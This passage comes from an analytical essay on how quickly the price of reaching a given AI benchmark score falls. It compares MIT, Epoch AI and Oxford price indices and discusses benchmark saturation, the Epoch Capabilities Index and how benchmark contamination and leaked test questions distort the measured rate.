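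Selling at a loss makes prices fall faster than costs only if the loss grows as a share of costs. If every seller charged half of its costs throughout, prices would fall as fast as costs. For losses alone to produce a fall of 5.3x a year over the 19 months of the MIT data, sellers who began by charging their full costs would have had to end by charging a fourteenth of them.

Competition can still cause sudden price drops. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to about half their price within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1. A drop of this kind cannot recur every year, because a profit margin cannot shrink further once it is gone. A forecast that extends the total rate therefore assumes that competition will keep lowering prices as it has so far, which a forecast based on the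 3x rate does not.

The 3x figure has weaknesses too. Firms that host open-weight models may be selling at a loss. In comments on an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, one of the group agreed that many hosts also consider speed when setting prices, and hoped that choosing the cheapest host would reduce the problem. The estimate also depends on including only models on the cost frontier. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year (0.6 to 2.4), less than the contribution of hardware alone.

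If some prices are below cost, the effect on proliferation depends on how people get access to the capability. A company can end a subsidy and raise the price of paid access overnight, but that wouldn't change the cost of running weights people have already downloaded.

### Falling prices at each level and rising prices at the top

While reaching a given score became cheaper, running the best available model became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this cost rose 3x to 18x a year across the three benchmarks. Both trends can occur together if, for example, the price of every score falls fivefold a year, but each year a new model sets a record by using so much more computation that it costs more to run than the previous year's record holder did.

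| Score | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| 70% | not available | $50 | $10 |
| 85% | not available | not available | $250 |

Along each row, the price falls fivefold a year. The price of the record, shown on the diagonal, rises from $10 to $50 to $250. A new capability therefore tends to be expensive at first and become cheap later, so forecasting its spread requires both the starting price and how fast it falls.

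Some of the progress in scores therefore comes from higher spending. To estimate how much, the MIT group fitted the trend in scores over time, first without controlling for the cost of the run and then controlling for it. For models on the GPQA Diamond cost frontier, holding cost fixed cut the yearly gain roughly in half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale. A score of 50% would rise to about 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second.

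The size of this effect depends on the benchmark and the sample. On AIME, the gain dropped only from 2.6 to 2.2. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, the gain was 1.00 with or without the cost, but seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### The dispute over rising bills

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has argued that rising costs will restrict access to the best AI. In a 2025 interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he said that the period when anyone could use the leading system for under a dollar a day was over. His greatest concern was that a developer or government might spend enormous sums running a powerful model for its own purposes.

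Later that year, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated what an hour of AI work costs. Ord used a chart from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, showing how each model's time horizon grows with spending. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes half the time. Ord divided the spending by the horizon. On this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

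Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that METR's trend partly reflects spending that cannot keep growing, and that practical use will increasingly lag behind it. Ord called the evidence moderate and noted that the costs for OpenAI's models were estimated from the older o1 and were perhaps several times too high.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) separates two reasons for rising costs. A model may need more computation for the same task, or it may be doing a larger task that would also cost more in human labour. Only the first makes AI less competitive with people. Greenblatt also points out that METR's curves show the results of stopping an agent early. An agent set up for a small budget would probably do better.

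METR's records of individual runs support this reply. When leading models succeed at tasks near the limit of their ability, the median cost is roughly 3% of what a human would charge, and that share has not risen across successive models. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Ord's method gives a much higher figure because a time horizon of that length also depends on successes at longer tasks, which the budget must also cover.

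The 3% figure is better evidence about the trend than about the level. It counts only successes, and models probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raises the cost noticeably for o1 and o3.

The disagreement matters here because it concerns the price at which a capability first appears. By Ord's estimate, a two-hour task cost $240 with GPT-5. At 3% of human cost, the same task would cost about $7. If the price fell 5x a year, it would take a little over two years to drop from $240 to $7.

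Epoch AI objects that every model in Ord's chart was among the best when it came out, so the chart cannot show how cheap each ability later became. If a task costs $50,000 when AI can first do it and the price falls 10x a year, it costs $500 two years later. But Epoch AI also accepts that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark results may exaggerate the fall in price.

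METR has since tried to measure directly when agents become more expensive than people. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already improved many times. METR estimated that human work on the project costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but it calls this figure very uncertain. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on computing, though The Decoder reports that agents have so far made only small contributions.

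## Epoch AI's 2026 estimate: a 13-fold yearly fall and the problem of saturated tests

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate that avoids two weaknesses of its 2025 analysis by measuring the cost per question instead of per token and by including reasoning models. Roodman, working with Luke Emberson, found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

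Epoch AI used five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill such as chess. For each date, it looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score, which could be a new model or an existing one set to reason less or stopped after fewer tokens. The table shows the results from Roodman and Bye's summary, with log rates added.

| Part of the data | Fall per quarter | Reduction factor per year | Log rate |
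|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 39% to 43% | 7x to 10x | 1.98 to 2.25 |
| Maths | 50% to 52% | 16x to 19x | 2.77 to 2.94 |
| All levels, average | 47% | 13x | 2.56 |
| A level just after a model first reaches it | 66% | 75x | 4.32 |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7x | 1.54 |

Costs do not always fall smoothly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A projection from this data in the spring of 2026 would have shown almost no change.

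The price in the summary's main example fell much faster than the average. OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80x a year, whereas at 13x a year the price would have fallen only 47-fold in the same time. The starting date is doubtful. Roodman and Bye give it as 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, but Epoch AI's capabilities data lists o3 itself under 16 April. If the 30-cent price is for o3, the fall took less time and the yearly rate is well over 150x.

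### Three years of measurements and five years of trend

Roodman and Bye say the price has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years, but the direct measurements cover only the last three. For the period from the full release of GPT-3 in November 2021 through 2022, they rely on "coarser evidence". TechSpot describes the earlier figures as estimates from other research and extrapolated trends.

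A 13-fold yearly fall compounds to about 2,200-fold over three years and 370,000-fold over five. The five-year figure is about 170 times larger because it assumes that the same rate held in the first two years. Appenzeller's estimate of a tenfold yearly fall from 2021 to 2024 gives that assumption some support, but it is based on the price per token on a single benchmark.

The comparison with other technologies also uses the five-year trend. In it, AI gets cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. These multiples are ratios of log rates. Battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, a log rate of 0.14 a year, and AI's log rate of 2.56 is 18 times that.

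### New levels get cheaper fastest

The last two rows of the table matter more to a safety planner than the average. Roodman and Bye describe the later fall as half as fast as the earlier one, which is true of the quarterly percentages, but in log rates it is closer to a third as fast.

They give the rate at only two ages. Suppose the log rate drops in a straight line between them, so that t years after a model first reaches the level it is 4.32 − 1.39t. Adding this up over time gives a total fall in log price of

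4.32t − 0.695t².

The price then falls about 38-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, or 350-fold altogether. A constant 13-fold yearly fall would give 169-fold over the same two years. On this assumption, 13-fold a year is the right rate only for a level about 15 months old.

At the average rate, a hundredfold fall in price takes 22 months. Under the straight-line assumption, the same fall takes about 16 months for a level that a model has only just reached. For a level first reached two years ago, it takes three years, even if the decline slows no further.

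The average also depends on the mix of new and old capability levels in the data. If half the observations are of new levels, whose prices fall 75x a year, and half are of two-year-old levels, whose prices fall 4.7x a year, averaging the log rates gives 19x a year. If only a quarter are of new levels, it gives 9x. The headline rate could therefore change from year to year simply because models set more or fewer records.

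### Why the fall slows down

Roodman and Bye offer one possible explanation. The first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down, and this effect then weakens.

A premium alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. If the price had fallen 4.7x a year from the start, it would have dropped 22-fold in two years instead of about 350-fold, so the faster early fall accounts for an extra factor of 16. For a premium to explain all of that, the first seller would need to charge 16 times as much, relative to its costs, as sellers do two years later. In the MIT study, Gundlach and colleagues could attribute only 1.2x to 2.5x a year to competition, margins and losses together, which is at most about 6x over two years.

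Heavy computation could explain more of it. Developers often set records by using more computation for each answer, as the rising cost of the best models suggests. Later models can then reach the same score with much less. If this is the main cause, new capability levels should also get cheaper quickly among open-weight models, whose hosts have little chance to charge a premium.

The price decline would slow somewhat even without technical progress. When a level is new, only one model qualifies. If further models arrive with prices drawn at random from an unchanging range, the second has a one in two chance of being the cheapest so far, and the tenth has a one in ten chance. The lowest price therefore drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Buyers still save money in this case, because they have more sellers to choose from.

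The age of a level is also hard to separate from the date when a model first reached it. Any level that was two years old by mid-2026 dates from mid-2024 or earlier, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Prices for those levels may have fallen slowly from the start. The MIT results are consistent with this, since prices fell much faster in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores than in the lowest. A general acceleration cannot explain why prices fell more slowly at older levels. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the fastest drops were recent, and the two-year-old levels were all observed in 2025 or 2026, so an acceleration would have made their price falls look faster. Levels first reached in 2025 will provide a better test, because if age is the cause, their price falls should slow to roughly 5x a year during 2027.

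Data from Artificial Analysis also show a very fast early fall. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post on the blog of the software company CatalystNeuro, tracks the cost per task of a recently reached level on the Artificial Analysis index. The cost fell 56-fold in under six months, from $1.22 in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August. At that rate, it would fall more than 3,000-fold in a full year. The post instead forecasts a fall of about 100-fold, and estimates that the fall over the previous year was about 30-fold.

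### What a point is worth near the ceiling

All of these rates depend on tests that can still distinguish between models, and benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. As a benchmark saturates, each percentage point represents more progress in the MIT regression, which uses the logit of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)). The slope of the logit is 1 / (s(1 − s)), which is 4 at a score of 50% and about 21 at 95%, so one more percentage point represents over five times as much progress at 95% as at 50%.

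The table shows this for a test of 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, along with the standard error of each score.

| Score | Logit | Value of one more point (50% = 1) | Standard error, in points | Standard error, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 25 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

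The error in logits grows as scores approach 100%, and at 99% it is five times as large as at 50%. High scores still look precise because the error in percentage points shrinks. If a model gets two of 198 questions wrong, then gets one of those two right on a second attempt, its score moves about as far on the logit scale as a score that rises from 50% to 67%.

The real range of a test is usually narrower than 0% to 100%. Guessing produces some correct answers on a multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key prevent even a perfect model from getting full marks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes corrections for both, which amount to

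corrected score = (s − g) / (c − g),

where g is the score from guessing and c is the highest score a model can get by answering correctly.

GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so g is 25%. The correction lowers GPT-4's score of 33%, one of the levels in the 2025 analysis, to 11%. TechSpot reports that the 2026 study mainly followed the cost of scoring at least 81.25%, which becomes exactly 75% after the correction. The 75% in the o3 and Luna example may be this corrected threshold.

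Wrong answer keys can greatly lower the highest score a model can reach on a test. Epoch AI reports an error rate of 43% in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's original version, which leaves a maximum score of 57%. A model that scored 50% had therefore reached about 88% of the maximum, although it seemed to have half the test left to solve.

Even a few errors in a test's answer key can distort comparisons between high-scoring models. Suppose that 5% of the answers in the key to a test like GPQA Diamond are wrong, undetected, and that two models score 90% and 94%. If the analyst corrects only for guessing, the models are 0.57 logits apart. If the analyst also accounts for the 95% ceiling that the wrong answers create, they are 1.67 logits apart, almost three times as far. A model could score above 95% only by matching some of the wrong answers, either by luck or because it had seen them.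 Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a public audit of benchmark quality by Epoch AI, which could help analysts find such ceilings.

### The longest price records are for old abilities

Epoch AI recorded a score of 87% on GPQA Diamond for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. That left later models at most 13 points to gain, and errors in the answer key may put some of those out of reach. Researchers can still use the test to measure the price of reaching 75%, but it has little room to define a new level for an ability that appeared in 2026.

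This makes it hard to forecast from price trends. Long price records exist only for capability levels that models reached long ago and that the best models now far exceed. A planner worried about a newly dangerous ability has at most a few months of prices for the relevant level. Prices for older levels now fall more slowly, so a planner who relied on their longer records would probably expect the new ability to spread later than it will.

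### Joining many tests into one scale

One remedy is to combine easy, medium and hard tests into a single scale, so that newer tests can continue to measure progress after older ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 59 benchmarks in this way and covers 264 models. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

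expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

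Two tests of equal difficulty can saturate at very different points. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work on unusual problems, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the others follow from the formula.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
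|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. An increase from 160 to 174 corresponds to a gain of 15 percentage points on WeirdML but only 4 on ARC-AGI, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from noise.

The index can also show progress after GPQA Diamond is saturated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is 24 points above GPT-5, released in August 2025, and a bigger gain than the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses no information about dates or computing power, so it does not build this upward trend into the scale.

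In the same month, Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026), working with Emilia Álvarez, introduced a method that starts with a wide range of possible values and calculates how probable each is given the test scores. Epoch AI reports the average and a 90% interval of the resulting probability distribution for each model. The index values of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, but Epoch AI can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It estimates a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

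With these probabilities, an analyst could use a cheap model's price only if the model has at least a 90% probability of matching the reference model, instead of accepting any model that scores above the threshold. Whether Phi 4 counted would then have been less likely to depend on a single point on GPQA Diamond.

### What the joined scale still assumes

The ECI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. The distances between models depend on this assumption, and a different curve could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. A gain of 10 points may therefore not be equally impressive everywhere on the scale, although Epoch AI says that in theory it should be. The choice of benchmarks also affects the spacing. Zhu found that dropping suspect benchmarks from a similar scale changed the distances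 between models but barely changed their ranking.

Saturated scores cause a problem even on a joined scale. The statistical model cannot use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, showed that this choice affects the results. By the statistical model's formula, on a test with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99% implies a capability 22 points above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% implies 33 points. An AI model's other scores limit the effect on its final index value.

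The index also treats general ability as a single quantity. A specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so a planner concerned about one dangerous skill could overlook that model. Tuning a model to the underlying benchmarks can also inflate its ECI. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this tuning, which would make those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

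If a model has several results on a benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps only the highest for the ECI. The model's ECI may therefore reflect expensive settings, and a price series that pairs it with the cost of a cheap setting would make the capability look cheaper than it is. The gap in scores between settings can be large. On the Artificial Analysis index, which rates each setting separately, CatalystNeuro lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 33.9 with low effort and 50.1 with extra-high effort.

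## The Oxford price index: what suspected contamination does to the rate

A price index can also measure quality with a scale that combines many benchmarks. Zhu, at Oxford, built such an index in 2026 and revised it that November. Its rate of 1.7x a year is at the bottom of the published range. When Zhu recalculated the rate without the benchmarks that looked contaminated, it fell by more than half on one method.

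### Matched-model and hedonic indices

Suppose two models are on sale in one month and a third joins them in the next.

| Model | Capability (θ) | Price in month 1 | Price in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 1 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 2 | not on sale | $2 |

A matched-model index doesn't change, however good or cheap C is, because A and B cost the same in both months and C has no earlier price to compare.

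The regression behind a hedonic index is

ln(price) = α + βθ + δ + ε,

where β is the price of one more unit of capability, δ applies only in the second month and ε is the part the equation leaves unexplained. A negative δ means that a model of given capability costs less than it did. A least-squares fit to the five prices gives β = 0.55 and δ = −0.28, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 24%.

The fit also shows where the fall comes from. Least squares makes the errors average zero within each month, so

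δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability.

The average log price is the same in both months (the geometric mean is $2), but average capability rises from 0.5 to 1. The whole fall, 0.55 × 0.5, therefore comes from better models.

The threshold method gives a third answer. The cheapest model with a capability of at least 1 costs $4 in the first month and $2 in the second, so the price has halved.

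With real data, Zhu runs the regression on 13 months at a time and keeps only the change between the last two months. He then moves the window forward by a month and repeats. The short windows allow β to change over time. In the first version of the study, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.2 times as much in the earliest window and 1.6 times as much in the latest.

### Ten benchmarks that hold the scale together

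The prices come mostly from archived web pages. Zhu collected 21,024 of them, along with 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, and could match prices to capability estimates for 500 models. The capability scale uses the equation

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error,

which is the ECI's S-shaped curve with an error term added. Here θ stands for capability, d for difficulty and a for the slope.

Few benchmarks have scores for both old and new models, so Zhu fitted the scale in two stages. The first stage used only ten benchmarks, called anchors, that had at least ten scored models on each side of July 2024 and enough spread among the later scores to separate models. The second stage kept the anchors' difficulties and slopes fixed and placed every other benchmark and model on the same scale. This makes the link between model generations explicit, but a defect in an anchor affects the whole scale.

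The capability estimates are also uncertain, so before running the analysis, Zhu decided to draw twenty plausible values of θ for each model, calculate the index with each set and combine the results. The typical error was about twice as large for the weakest fifth of models as for the strongest fifth, mainly because fewer people had tested the weaker ones. This complicates tracking the lowest price for a given level, since the cheapest model that reaches it may well be one that few people have tested.

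### A fall concentrated in 2025

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell at a log rate of 0.07 a year, or about 7%. The hedonic index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89 for the log rate. As in the three-model example, the entire fall in the hedonic index came from the rising capability of the models on sale.

The quality-adjusted price fell unevenly, with half of the decline in two months and none between January and July 2026. An annual log rate of 0.51 adds up to 0.77 over 18 months, so the price roughly halved during 2025 and then stopped falling. A variant with 25-month windows, which can measure only January to July 2026, shows a slight price increase.

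Because the rate depends on a few large movements, it also depends on the choice of dates. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers it to 0.43, and adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73. The first version of the study included August, but Zhu had taken that month's prices from live pages rather than archived ones. Only nine listings matched between July and August. When Zhu matched models by name instead, the median price change among 203 models was zero.

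The revision therefore ends in July. The choice is reasonable, although Zhu discloses having made it after seeing how much August mattered, and says that a rule fixed before the inspection would have kept the month.

### How the audit looks for contamination

A contaminated benchmark should seem too easy for the models that could have trained on it. Examiners have long used a similar check, called differential item functioning, to find questions that are easier for one group of students than for others of the same ability. Zhu applied it to whole benchmarks in four steps.

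1. Fit the capability scale, which predicts each model's score on each anchor.
2. Split the models into an earlier and a later group.
3. For each anchor, add a term that lets its difficulty differ between the groups: logit(score) = a(θ − d − γc) + error, where c is 1 for later models and 0 for earlier ones. A negative γ means that the benchmark is easier for later models than their capability predicts.
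4. Flag the anchor if the extra term improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

Scores bunch together near the top of a test, which can look like a difference between groups. Zhu therefore let each anchor's curve bend before adding the group term, and counted only the flags that remained.

The original plan was to compare models released before each benchmark's publication, which could not have trained on its questions, with models released afterward. Seven of the ten anchors had too few earlier models. All 215 MMLU scores, for example, come from models released after MMLU. Zhu therefore relied on a backup comparison, also planned in advance, which groups models by calendar year of release.

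| Anchor | What it covers | p-value by release year | p-value before and after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.0005 | too few earlier models |
| WinoGrande | common-sense sentence puzzles | under 0.0001 | too few earlier models |
| ARC | school science (unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 0.0008 | too few earlier models |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 0.0002 | too few earlier models |
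| HellaSwag | choosing how a passage continues | 0.0004 | too few earlier models |
| GSM8K | primary-school maths | 0.0011 | too few earlier models |
| MATH level 5 | competition maths | 0.059 | too few earlier models |
| OTIS Mock AIME | competition maths | 0.51 | under 0.0001 |
| WeirdML | unusual machine-learning tasks | 0.89 | under 0.0001 |
| METR time horizons | length of task an agent can finish | too few later models | 0.026 |

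The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the benchmark worked the same way for both groups. The comparison by year can test nine of the anchors and flags the first six in the table.

Zhu does not treat a flag as proof of contamination, since a flag can have several other causes. Later models differ from earlier ones in more than their exposure to test questions. If training has improved reasoning faster than general knowledge, for instance, a scale that gives each model a single capability score will misjudge later models on both kinds of test. Zhu found some sign of this in GSM8K, where models' rankings agree poorly with their rankings on the older knowledge tests. A small p-value also doesn't show the direction of the difference, and contamination would explain only a benchmark that is unexpectedly easy for later models.

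Who supplied the scores may matter too. Developers supplied most of the scores for five of the six flagged anchors, while Epoch AI or other outside groups supplied those for the three that passed. Developers choose which old tests to report and how to run them, and a change in either choice could produce a flag even if no questions had leaked.

WeirdML is a useful check on the method because contamination is an unlikely explanation for its scores. Its author keeps the thirteen newer tasks hidden, according to the benchmark's page, *WeirdML*. Yet the comparison before and after publication flags it as strongly as any benchmark in the table. The comparison flagged all three anchors it could test, which suggests that it detects general differences between generations of models at least as readily as leaked questions.

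### Why the same ranking can give a different rate

Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without the six flagged anchor benchmarks. The price index changed considerably, even though the new ranking of 496 models was almost identical to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Rank correlation, the usual standard for AI leaderboards, measures only the order of the models, while the price index also depends on the distances between them.

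Four invented models show how this can happen. Two are on sale in 2025 and two in 2026.

| Model | Year | Price | Capability on the first scale | Capability on the second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2025 | $1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2025 | $1.28 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F | 2026 | $1.00 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| G | 2026 | $1.28 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Both scales rank the models in the same order: D, E, F, G. Within each year, the stronger model is half a unit better and has a log price 0.25 higher, so β is 0.5 on both scales. Average prices don't change between years. Average capability rises by 1.8 on the first scale, which gives a log rate of 0.5 × 1.8, or 0.9. It rises by only 0.8 on the second, which gives a log rate of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

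The rate changed because the second scale narrowed the gap between the two years but not the gaps within each year. If it had reduced every distance by the same proportion, β would have risen to compensate and the rate would have stayed the same. Removing the flagged anchors can narrow the gap between years because they are mostly old tests that account for much of the measured distance between generations.

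The size of the change in the real index depends on how Zhu handles uncertainty in the capability estimates.

| Capability estimates | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 |
| Twenty draws per model, as planned in advance | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 |

If the estimates are treated as exact, a hundredfold fall in price takes about five years with all ten anchors and twelve without the flagged six. A third approach, which adjusts each estimate for its expected error, gives a difference of 0.40. But under the method Zhu specified in advance, the difference is too small to establish. That method also generally gives lower rates, probably in part because random draws add noise to θ. Noise in an explanatory variable usually pulls its coefficient towards zero, and with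 a smaller β the index adjusts less for improvements in models.

The lower rates may not be more accurate. Removing the six flagged anchors leaves WeirdML, METR's time horizons and two sets of competition maths problems, a much narrower selection. By Zhu's measure, both maths anchors also became saturated during the period, MATH level 5 in May 2025 and OTIS Mock AIME in April 2026. Saturated anchors make recent models look closer together than they are, which could lower the measured rate even without contamination.

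### The withdrawn claim about the price per task

The first version of the study also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling while the price per token continued to fall. Its central estimate was that the log price per task rose by 0.47 a year, with an interval from −0.45 to 1.39. Zhu withdrew the claim in the revision, which concludes only that the data do not establish a decline in the quality-adjusted price per task.

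To get a price per task, Zhu multiplied each month's token price by the number of tokens the model used on a set of test tasks. But Zhu had only one token count for each model, measured on the current test suite, and applied it to all earlier months. A model's price per task could therefore change only when its token price did. If an update had halved the number of tokens a model needed, the index would not have shown the saving.

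The choice of tasks can even reverse the trend. Suppose an older and a newer model both cost $10 per million tokens. On typical 2025 questions, the older model used 2,000 tokens and the newer one needs 1,000, so the price per question fell from 2 cents to 1 cent. On a harder 2026 suite, the older model stops without finishing after 3,000 tokens, while the newer one finishes after 6,000. If an analyst applies these later counts to 2025, the price per task appears to have doubled from 3 cents to 6 cents.

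The series was also short, and the claim rested on seven-month windows. With the usual 13-month windows, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. The MIT group avoided the problem with the tasks by taking its token counts from the same benchmarks whose scores it held constant.

### When contamination biases a price trend

Contamination inflates scores, and its effect on the measured rate of price decline depends on which models are more contaminated. If the model that set the capability level and the cheaper models that later reach it are equally contaminated, the analyst overstates the ability at that level but can still get the rate right. If the model that set the level is more contaminated, the later models have to reach a score inflated more than their own, and the measured decline is too slow. The measured decline is too fast only if the later models are more contaminated.

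The same condition applies to a regression. Suppose contamination adds an amount to measured capability that grows by g each year. Then a fixed measured capability represents g less true capability every year, and

measured log rate = true log rate + βg.

If contamination is constant, g is zero and the bias disappears.

This gives a rough test of how far contamination could explain Zhu's result. The point estimates fell 57%, from 0.89 to 0.38. Since the whole decline comes from rising capability, contamination would have to account for more than half of the apparent improvement in the models on sale if it were the only cause and β stayed the same. To judge whether that is plausible, researchers need to know how much scores drop on questions that models cannot have seen.

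### Fresh questions for an old test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured this for GSM8K. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the same style and without help from language models. They checked that the new set was no harder than the old. Annotators asked to find the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other annotators solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes. Two models that predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

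Many newer models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models showed this drop. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

This pattern makes prices appear to fall faster than they do, because expensive leading models usually reach a capability level first and smaller, cheaper ones reach it later. The 900-fold rate comes from Phi 4, a later model in the Phi family.

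But memorised answers explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions, a sign of having been trained on them, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reward model used in its training may have passed on information about the right steps. The Llemma models were trained on a few GSM8K problems but showed no clear benefit.

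Overfitted models could also solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6% on GSM1k, but it still answered over half of the problems correctly, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Most of the apparent saving from using the smaller model was therefore real, at least for primary-school maths.

### Newer evidence of leaked questions

The 2024 results cannot show how contaminated today's models are. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) described an experiment on four open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and its reference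 answer matched.

| Model | GSM8K leaked | GPQA leaked | HumanEval leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 0% | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 34.6% | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The GPQA column refers to the main question set, which is larger than the Diamond set. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash drops from first to last when leaked questions earn no credit.

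That correction probably overstates the effect of leakage, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K, and 17.2% after the correction. Only 19.9% of the questions were not flagged as leaked, so it answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the flagged ones. Either leakage added only a few points to its score, or the strict matching rule missed many questions that the model had also seen, and only a test on new questions could show which.

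The wide differences between models matter more for a price series than the average does. If ERNIE and DeepSeek both passed a GSM8K threshold, the series would treat them alike, and the cheaper one would set the price.

Contamination may also be growing from one version of a model to the next. The same researchers gave two models from the Chinese company Moonshot 63 programming tasks with hidden grading rules. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules without being told them on 9 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. An automatic judge identified these cases, so the counts are approximate.

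*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) ran a broader check, using 90 models to test whether those released after the AIME 2025 questions became public scored higher on that benchmark than their MATH-500 scores would predict. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The test would not detect contamination that raised scores on both benchmarks, since every model in the sample came out after MATH-500.

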